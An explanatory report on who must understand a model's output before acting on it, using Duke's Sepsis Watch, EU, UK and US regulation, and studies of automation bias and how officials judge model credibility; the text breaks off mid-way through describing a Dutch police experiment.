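# Who in an organisation must understand an algorithm's output before acting on it, and how non-developers judge whether to trust it

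## What happens between a model's output and a decision?

Hospitals, police forces, government departments and companies act on the outputs of statistical and machine-learning models, such as risk scores, alerts, ranked lists, forecasts, marked images and text. The people who handle these outputs are mostly non-developers, such as nurses and loan officers, who use, pass on or approve them without having helped to build the model and may never meet the people who did.

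Laws and company rules require some of these people to understand an output before somebody acts on it, but in practice, who has to understand it, and how well, depends on how an organisation divides the work. One hospital alert shows this division clearly.

### The path of a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and flags possible cases. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built one such system, Sepsis Watch, and began using it in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built and launched it. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*,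 Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight nurses in early 2019.

The developers were statisticians, data scientists and engineers working alongside clinicians. They trained a neural network on 42,000 past hospital stays to estimate, every hour, how likely a patient was to meet a set definition of sepsis within the next four hours. Developers can see the code, the data and the definition, but not the patient. At Duke, the lead statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff in the month before launch and left it to clinicians to promote the system to their peers.

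Validators then test how well the model performs on cases that were not used to build it. Sepsis Watch ran silently on live data for three months, and senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. The team also had to choose the score above which a patient counted as high-risk. It based this cutoff partly on staffing, having decided that one nurse should handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour. A physician who later heard that a patient was "high risk" would be unlikely to guess that a nurse's workload had affected the cutoff. A test at Duke also doesn't establish how well the model performs elsewhere. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes how researchers later ran it on 205,005 patient visits at Summa Health, a community health system with four emergency departments.

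Duke built its own model, so it had no purchaser, but many hospitals buy theirs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The purchaser sees the vendor's documents and test results, plus whatever it measures itself. It has no say in the design, because Epic fixes the model's structure and inputs, but it knows the data well, because it trains the model on its own past patients.

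An interpreter explains a model's outputs to the people who act on them. At Duke, rapid response nurses, who cover emergencies across the hospital, did this job. On a tablet they saw a coloured card for each patient: black for someone who already met the sepsis criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. For every black or red card, the nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the emergency physician. The nurse could not see the patient or the reasons for the colour. Physicians asked for those reasons, but one nurse told Sandhu and colleagues, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way."

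The decision-maker is the person whose action or signature puts an output into effect. Here it was the attending emergency physician, who could examine the patient but knew the model mainly through phone calls that often interrupted other work. No patient was added to the treatment list without this physician's agreement.

A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders oversaw them all, approved changes to Sepsis Watch and read a weekly report on it. Four of the report's eight measures covered the flow of patients through the app, and the other four covered how promptly staff completed the recommended tests and treatments. None counted false alarms or missed cases, so the committee could tell from the report whether people were using the system, but not how often it was right.

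### Five meanings of "understanding"

Did these people understand the alert? That depends on which of five things the word stands for:

1. what the output measures
2. how accurate the model is in general
3. why it gave this output in this case
4. when it tends to fail
5. what action the output justifies

It can be hard to know what an output measures. Epic's model produces a score from 0 to 100, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The number of sepsis cases also depends on the definition used. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, one standard definition produced 5,832 cases, another 3,881 and another 2,366. The definition behind Epic's model treats an infection as suspected when clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so the model is partly predicting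 what clinicians will do. Wong and colleagues add that alerts may change how often clinicians place those orders, which could make the model look more accurate than it is.

Staff usually see a model's general accuracy as a single number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) argues that this number doesn't help a clinician who has just received an alert decide what to do. The 2026 tests of Epic's model support this. The AUC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But when the cut-off at each hospital was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth developed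 sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. MetroHealth's alerts were less reliable despite its higher AUC because sepsis was rarer there.

In the University of Michigan's figures, 41 of every 1,000 visits involve sepsis. The model flags 60% of those, about 25, and 17% of the other 959, about 163. Of the 188 flagged visits, 25 involve sepsis, or 13%. That percentage is far more useful to a physician responding to an alert than the model's AUC of 0.82.

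Even the 13% depends on which alerts count as correct. If sepsis must follow within four hours, staff at the four health systems would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counts, they would have had to check between 4 and 8. Outside tests of Epic's first model gave even less consistent results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

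Duke's clinical leaders deliberately gave low priority to explaining why the model produced a particular output. Sepsis has many causes but its treatment is much the same for all of them, so they accepted a less interpretable model in return for better performance. That was reasonable for choosing a treatment, but it left nurses unable to explain the model's outputs, and some physicians came up with their own theories. One had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, and concluded that cultures weighed heavily in the model. The theory was plausible, since the inputs included tests and treatments that clinicians order when they already suspect infection. If it was correct, many of those calls were prompted by the physician's own suspicion.

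Models tend to fail in particular situations. The second Epic model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of the sepsis patients met the criteria before it could do so. A nurse who knows only the model's average accuracy could easily take the absence of an early alert as reassurance. Dutta and colleagues also found that the model discriminated less well among sicker patients. For sepsis within eight hours, its AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

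A person can know all of this and still take the wrong action in response to an output. Sendak and colleagues describe a model that predicted death in hospital, which its team intended as a prompt for early conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment. During planning, somebody asked whether it could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care. This reminded the team of an earlier model for pneumonia patients, which had predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could safely stay at home would have been dangerous. At Duke, a red card justified looking at the chart and making a phone call, but not giving antibiotics.

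The same paper proposes a one-page "Model Facts" label, based on food and drug labels, with sections on how the model calculates its score, how well it performs, what to use it for and what to avoid. The label covers every meaning on the list except the reason for an individual output. Its designers wanted it tested before anyone adopted it. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) showed an example of the label and two other formats to eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, who found none of the three sufficient alone. A central request was for a clear description of the patients whose data the model was built on, so that clinicians could judge whether their own patient was similar.

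People in different roles need different items from the list. Duke's team learned early that trends and statistics mattered to hospital leaders, while individual patient cases mattered to clinicians. A committee deciding whether to keep a model needs to know how accurate it is in that hospital. A physician treating one patient needs to know what action the alert justifies and whether the patient is a kind of case the model is known to miss, but probably doesn't need the AUC.

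### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's confidence that a model's outputs will be right. Credibility is narrower. It is how far people regard an output as good enough evidence to act on. Reliance is the behaviour of letting an output change what one does, whether or not one trusts it.

The Duke physicians described relying on Sepsis Watch without trusting it. They told Sandhu and colleagues that it missed important cases and raised false alarms, and they trusted it less than the nurses did. But even when they did not believe an alert, they reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. This is rational. If about one alert in eight is correct, as at Michigan, a physician has good reason to doubt each one and still check the patient again. Conversely, a physician may believe an alert but change nothing because the patient is already being treated. Duke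 later stopped requiring nurses to call about such patients.

Appropriate reliance means following an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Duke nurses worried that a colleague who knew little about sepsis might rely on the model this way. An override is a decision that departs from the output, and a count of overrides alone is little help in judging whether they were correct. At Michigan's rates, a physician could dismiss 163 of 188 alerts without making a mistake, even though a usage report would make the physician seem unwilling to follow the model.

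Some clinicians decide in stages whether to rely on a model. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (December 2025), participants first learned their way around the screen, then worked out how the model operated, then weighed the risk and uncertainty, and finally decided whether to rely on it and under what safeguards. They could explore patient scenarios freely, whereas an emergency physician on the phone with a nurse has to go through most of these stages in one conversation.

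### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is a user's inability to see why a model produced a given output. In 2016 Jenna Burrell divided it by cause into secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the model. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) pairs each cause with a remedy. Owners keep models secret to protect their intellectual property. Legislation could push organisations towards open-source systems, though companies and governments have strong reasons to resist. Most people lack the skill to follow how a model works, but education can help, as can independent experts who advise those affected. The main remedy for complexity is a simpler model, which may be less accurate. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains that complex models are opaque because their calculations do not translate into terms people can reason with.

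Training can remove only the lack of skill; it cannot give people access to a vendor's code or make a neural network small enough for a person to follow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people with the right expertise may be unable to examine a whole model because it has too many connections and weights. Institutions face a similar limit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends Burrell's argument to regulators, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices overwhelm the capacity for review.

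Ending secrecy also doesn't guarantee scrutiny. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) describes the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy and emissions that anyone could inspect. Very few people did, and the developers felt that publishing the model had made people less inclined to contest its results. The same article quotes a developer of Pensim2, another British model, who worked with its parameters but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place". The developer had full access to the model, and the parameters came from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, so none of Burrell's causes quite fits this case. Colleagues had not passed on the knowledge, and better records would have helped more than a training course.

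Still, complexity mainly hides the reason for an individual output. Staff can learn what a score measures, how often it is right, where it fails and what to do next without anyone examining the model's inner workings, provided that somebody has tested it and passes on the results. That is the best argument for training non-developers, who need a different course from an introduction to neural networks.

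### What each kind of study can establish

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from field studies, in which researchers observe or interview people who work with a live system. These studies can reveal things the researchers had not thought to ask about. For example, a questionnaire on whether physicians trusted Sepsis Watch could have recorded their doubts and missed the extra tests they ordered. But a study of 15 volunteers at one hospital, four of whom had helped to design the system, cannot show how common a reaction is or whether patients did better.

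*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (October 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians in which 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. The survey measured stated attitudes, and the Duke interviews show how much behaviour can differ from them.

Experiments can isolate the effect of an output by giving it to some people and giving others the same case without it. When researchers know the right answers, they can also directly measure whether people rely on the output appropriately. These experiments are usually less realistic, because participants often judge prepared cases without the pressure of waiting patients. Randomising inside a working hospital is hard. Sendak and colleagues considered it but instead compared results before and after the launch, partly because expert clinicians can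 struggle to do a task both with and without computer support, and partly because the few intensively trained nurses might have carried their new habits over to the comparison patients. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of everything else that changed in the meantime. At Duke, for example, one physician described becoming so conscious of sepsis, and of the nurses upstairs watching for it, that they half expected the nurses' call before it came.

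## Who do laws and company rules say must understand the output?

No major law requires everyone who handles an output to understand it in all five ways. Legislators and regulators generally expect developers and independent reviewers to know how accurate a model is and where it fails. They expect less of the person who acts on the output, who usually needs only the competence to interpret it and the authority to reject it. Hardly anyone has a firm duty to know why a model produced a particular output. In 2026 the EU, the UK and US regulators relaxed or postponed some of these rules.

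### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer, while one that builds its own, as Duke did, would be both.

Article 4 covers providers and deployers of every kind of AI system and has applied since February 2025. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and the people they will use the system on. They do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".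 Legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. A company can therefore probably comply by running a suitable course, even if some attendees still can't explain what a score measures.

The stricter duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change the main articles on understanding (13, 14 and 26).

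Under Article 13, the provider must supply most of the knowledge. Its instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. The provider's duty to supply the reasons behind an individual output is much weaker. It must describe the system's ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks this ability apparently has nothing to describe. Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but it covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A deployer could often describe these without knowing why the model gave that score.

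Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it during use can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, two competent people must also each confirm a match before anybody acts on it. National or EU law can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

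Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It doesn't specify a qualification or a minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise the work. A hospital organised like Duke could name the nurse who reads the alerts as overseer, or the physician who decides on treatment, or both. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Somebody has to know how the system performs locally to make that judgement, and Duke's committee would have struggled to make it from a weekly report that left out the model's errors.

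Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The European Union postponed their application to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. If a provider put the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly. A private employer that keeps using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 may therefore never have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

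The amended Act also lets the European Commission limit Articles 13 and 14 for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital must still appoint competent people even where a device maker's duties are reduced.

### Human involvement in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can stay outside this rule by having a person take the decision, but European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. They expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In December 2023,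 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. So having an employee at the lender sign off the result doesn't necessarily keep the score outside the rule.

British law still treats decisions made without human involvement differently, but since 5 February 2026 it has let organisations make more of them. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations must tell those affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The same reform rewrote the law enforcement rules in the Data Protection Act. Under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), these now treat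 a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its interpretation of the law for consultation on 31 March 2026 in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says that, for employers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. A recruiter who sees only the candidates that a ranking tool has let through can do neither for those it rejected. Organisations do not apply the idea of human involvement consistently, according to evidence cited in the ICO's *ADM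 impact assessment* (2026), a draft from May. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected to follow the final guidance.

The statutory test is the person's part in the decision, and there is no explicit standard for what they must know about the model. A reviewer would struggle to influence a decision sensibly without knowing what the score measures and what action it justifies, but they could have full authority and no idea how often the model is wrong. The rule also gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only, since a convincing appearance of human involvement may be enough to avoid the safeguards until somebody challenges it.

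### Developers, users and reviewers in US banks

In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which expected people who had neither built nor used a model to validate it. On 17 April 2026 both regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

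The new guidance keeps separate jobs. Take a model that estimates how likely borrowers are to default:

- The developers state what the model is for, choose its data and assumptions, and test it, for instance on borrowers from a later period.
- The loan managers who use it need to understand its limitations, report surprising results and consider other information alongside the score.
- The validators examine its design and compare predicted defaults with actual ones, before the bank first uses the model and at intervals afterwards.
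- Internal auditors do not repeat the validation. They check whether the bank's whole process is rigorous and whether staff follow it.

Validators and other reviewers provide what the regulators call "effective challenge", which requires the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Standing matters because many review arrangements let the business ignore an expert who finds a serious fault. Neither the AI Act nor data protection law explicitly sets all three requirements for people who review models as a whole.

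The regulators expect users to know when a model fails and what it is suitable for. They warn that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if misused, as the hospital pneumonia model could have been. But they do not expect users to know why a borrower received a particular score. Even validators have some freedom when a model's theory is hard to assess, and can use measures of interpretability or compare the model's results with those of other models.

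The 2026 version is looser than SR 11-7. The regulators now judge validation by its rigour "rather than on organizational structure", so a separate validation department matters less. They aim the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

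They also left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they consider both new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such models. For now, detailed guidance covers who should challenge a credit score, but the bank alone decides what controls to apply to a chatbot's summary of the same borrower's accounts.

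### Can a clinician review the basis of a recommendation?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the clinician's understanding when it decides whether software is a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four legal conditions. It must not process medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information about patients or general medical knowledge, and it must support or provide recommendations to health professionals. It must also let those professionals "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

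The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it works in general, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The guidance also recommends that the software point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

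The FDA's policy on clinical decision support comes closer than the other regimes to expecting reasons for an individual output, but the agency has lowered its expectations. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that the 2022 version called for a detailed description of the algorithm's logic, which developers of machine-learning models may struggle to give. A description of the general approach is now enough.

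Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and expects automation bias to increase under time pressure. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain may be exempt, but software that does this for acute back pain after an injury is a device. Software that warns that a patient may develop sepsis within four hours would very probably be a device too. Other cases are less clear, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

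Software that fails the test can still reach hospitals, but the FDA oversees it as a device and does some of the checking that a clinician has no time to do. The test applies to what the developer intends and provides, so a physician who never opens the explanation does not breach it. A hospital that wants its physicians to read the explanation must require it.

### Roles inside an organisation

The most explicit list of internal roles comes from the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance is mainly meant to help organisations explain decisions to the people affected. The ICO published it in May 2020, and it was not a statutory code (SCL, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, 2020). The guidance has been under review since the UK changed its data protection law in June 2025.

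The ICO's *Explaining AI decisions part 3* sets out who does what. A product manager defines what the system must do and explain, and how it might affect people. The development team collects suitable data, builds and tests the model, and makes sure it can produce the necessary explanations. An "implementer" uses the output in a decision, as the emergency physician did at Duke. Compliance staff, including the data protection officer, check that the system follows the law and the organisation's policies. Senior managers are responsible overall for making sure the system is explainable enough, whether the organisation built or bought it. In a small organisation one or two people may hold all these roles, which is practical but removes the independent challenge that bank regulators value.

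In their guidance, the ICO and the Turing Institute recommend training implementers in the statistical nature of outputs, the limits of the system, and the risks of excessive trust and unjustified distrust. Implementers also have to turn the system's statistical reasons into an explanation that makes sense to the person concerned. This is harder than the task Article 26 of the AI Act sets for an overseer, who could reject an output without explaining it to anyone.

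AI companies divide the work in a similar way when they decide whether to release a new model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff report on a model's dangerous capabilities and how well its safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, similar reports go to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision and share it with the board before a release, along with the feedback they received. Leaders at both companies need to understand what the test results justify, but they depend on others to tell them how far to trust the tests.

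### Can people do what the rules assume?

Most of these rules rely on a person being able to recognise and reject a bad output. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by an algorithm, insisting that officials keep discretion to depart from its advice, and requiring human input to be "meaningful".

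Green first objected that the evidence does not support any of these oversight rules. In the experiments and field studies he reviewed, people often followed bad advice, and when they departed from an algorithm's advice, they frequently made the decision worse. Explanations did not reliably solve these problems. He also objected that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. A government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and when something goes wrong, people can blame the official instead of those who chose the algorithm.

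Green therefore wanted to shift the burden of proof to institutions. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency went ahead.

Other researchers accept much of this diagnosis but still see a role for human overseers. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with measures such as collective decisions and limited terms of office. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that for oversight to work, an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions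 that fit the role. On this view, poor results in an experiment may only show that one of these conditions was missing. The AI Act covers power and information in some detail, but for an overseer who is tired and has two minutes per case, it provides only for vaguely defined "support".

Green's argument also applies more strongly to some jobs than others. An emergency physician can examine the patient and so has evidence the model lacks. An official who reads a risk score alongside the file that produced it has much less to check it against. The Duke physicians' habit of looking again when they doubted an alert was useful oversight, even if they could not have said why the model was wrong.

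Two tests from 2025 support Green's main concern. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

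These people had the authority to reject the advice. But discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so it is hard to see when judging one applicant at a time. An analyst could find it in an afternoon by comparing acceptance rates for men and women. For this kind of failure, making one person responsible for checking the overall results is probably more useful than giving each decision-maker more training.

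The other test is more directly about training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI outputs critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from being misled by bad advice. Twenty hours is far more training than many employers are likely to offer under the weakened Article 4.

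Organisations could run a version of this test by mixing outputs they know to be wrong into practice cases and counting how many their staff catch. None of these regimes expressly requires them to do so before relying on human oversight.

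## How do people who cannot inspect a model judge its credibility?

Anyone expected to reject a model's bad outputs needs a way to recognise them. Most people who work with a model have never seen its code and couldn't understand it if they had, so they rely on other signs, most often whether the output looks right.

Daan Kolkman, a sociologist and data scientist, studied how officials in the British and Dutch governments judged the credibility of models between 2013 and 2016. He followed eight models through 38 interviews with developers and policy analysts, 41 documents, and observation of people at work. One, Pensim2, simulated pension reforms for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Another, SAFFIER II, forecast the Dutch economy. The models were not necessarily very accurate, partly because they forecast so far ahead, but officials found them useful. One official told Kolkman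 that "everyone sort of suspends their disbelief" about the precision of Pensim2. Negotiations over a reform went better once all sides accepted the same estimate of its cost.

In *The usefulness of algorithmic models in policy making* (2020), Kolkman attributes much of the models' value to how they make policy options comparable. But a shared figure can be wrong, and a reform that everyone agreed was cost-neutral may turn out to be expensive.

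### Four kinds of check

Kolkman sorted the ways in which people judged a model into intuitive, formal, procedural and evaluative checks.

Most of the people he interviewed never ran a model themselves and relied on intuitive checks. They compared what they knew of the model's workings with their own understanding of the subject, and its outputs with other sources, such as a newspaper article or a second model. They were inclined to trust results that fitted. Anyone can make these checks in minutes without technical skill, but someone new to pensions policy has little to compare the results with. Officials also cannot check a forecast of pension spending in 2050 against the actual figure, as a radiologist can check a model's reading against the scan.

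Formal checks apply an analytical technique to the model. In a sensitivity analysis, for instance, an analyst varies one input, such as the inflation rate, and sees how far the outputs move. Only someone who can run the model can do this, so policy staff who only received the results could not. Learning to run a model was slow, and for some models people needed up to a year before they could manage alone. One step in running Pensim2 was to fill in a worksheet with thirteen settings, some labelled in abbreviations and jargon. Even people who could run a model might find a sensitivity analysis impractical if each run took several hours.

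Procedural checks record what a model is and who has examined it. One team logged every problem and request in a central place, entered each change in a shared spreadsheet, and had a user or developer sign off each stage. British officials had a recent reason to take such care. Kemper and Kolkman recount that the government cancelled the bidding for the West Coast rail franchise in 2012 because of mistakes in the process, and that a review of the models behind important government decisions appeared the following year.

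These checks need patience more than mathematical skill. One modeller said that people typically ask for a figure, hear that quality assurance will take twelve weeks, and reply that they need an answer now. People outside the team usually understand little of the log, so they know only that it exists.

Evaluative checks set out a model's strengths and weaknesses, often with the help of outsiders. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, and the US Congressional Budget Office both reviewed Pensim2. Hardly anyone has the money and expertise to carry out such a review, but its verdict is easy to cite afterwards. Reviews do become dated, and the Institute's was from 2004. Around a decade later, a developer told Kolkman that the team had commissioned nothing as formal since the early audits but felt that those audits put the model "on a secure basis".

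People with the skill for all four kinds of check can still disagree. In 2007 British officials used the MARKAL energy model to estimate the cost of meeting the targets in the Climate Change Act. One interviewee knew experienced modellers who thought this was a great use of the model, and at least one who thought nobody should use it to forecast such a number. Reading the code would not have settled their disagreement, which was about what the output justified.

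### The property forecast that looked wrong

One of the eight models forecast how many property deeds an organisation would have to process. An official whom Kolkman calls Sander was used to seeing more mortgage deeds than conveyance deeds, which transfer ownership of a property. One year the model forecast the opposite. Sander's team reasoned that every sale needed a mortgage, so sales could not outnumber mortgages. They lowered the forecast for conveyance deeds to match the one for mortgages, but the model's original forecast turned out to be right.

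An experienced person could easily have made the same mistake. But some people buy property without a mortgage, and the pattern staff had seen for years did not guarantee what would happen next. The team tested the output against a belief without checking whether that belief was true.

A colleague, Cor, also questioned the model when its outputs felt wrong, but checked it by comparing its forecasts for 2005 to 2009 with the number of deeds the organisation had actually handled. The model had predicted too few deeds while the economy was growing and too many after the downturn in 2008 and 2009. Staff could use this comparison to judge when the next forecast was likely to be wrong and in which direction, whereas they could use Sander's check only to accept or reject a single figure.

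Kolkman counts Cor's comparison as a formal check and stresses the expertise that such checks demand. This one required less than most. A non-developer could do it with old forecasts, workload figures and some arithmetic, if somebody had kept the forecasts. But five years with one downturn is thin evidence of how a model behaves in downturns, and nobody can yet check a pension forecast for 2050 this way.

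Both of them found intuition useful for choosing what to investigate. Another official described giving puzzling results "a good pounding" to find out whether there was a good reason for them or a fault in the model. This habit leaves outputs that look normal untested, even when they are wrong.

### From policy models to machine learning

The developers of these eight models started from a theory of how, say, pensions or the housing market worked and then fitted its parameters to data. None of the models relied purely on machine learning, which derives most of the relationships from the data. The difference probably matters, since Kolkman and van Maanen (2024), in *Algorithmic models through a representational lens*, argue that an algorithm's form affects whether it becomes established in an organisation. They compare SAFFIER II with a risk model that the Dutch tax authority used to look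 for benefit fraud and with the algorithm that graded British pupils in place of their A-level exams, which officials later abandoned.

Machine-learning models are harder to judge by intuition. An official can ask whether Pensim2 applies a pension rule correctly, but a Duke physician could not ask a similar question about Sepsis Watch and could only compare its output with the patient. Cor's kind of check, which relies on a model's record, is often easier with machine learning, because a model that scores thousands of cases a month can build up a record quickly, whereas a pension model may need decades.

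Some evidence from the same period suggests that intuition remained important. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports how 27 people in five countries, mostly public servants and contractors, described machine-learning projects in areas such as tax, policing and prisons. A modeller in a national justice ministry warned that when a system was combined with professional judgement, staff might use it only when it matched their intuition. Analysts at tax agencies said they could build neural networks but often chose simpler models because colleagues accepted them more readily.

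One contractor, building a risk score for knife crime among gang members, cut the model from 18,000 variables to eight so that people could see how it worked. With eight familiar variables, a police officer could again judge intuitively whether a score was plausible, but not how often the model was right. For accuracy, the contractor had agreed a target of about 75% with the police beforehand. Most of Veale's interviewees built or managed the systems, so their accounts of users were second-hand.

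### Officers and the escape route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested 124 Dutch police officers in an online survey in 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case they chose one of two places to go to cut off the suspects, and a mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would favour. For example, officers would want to wait near the motorway for cash machine robbers, who almost always flee that way in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason.

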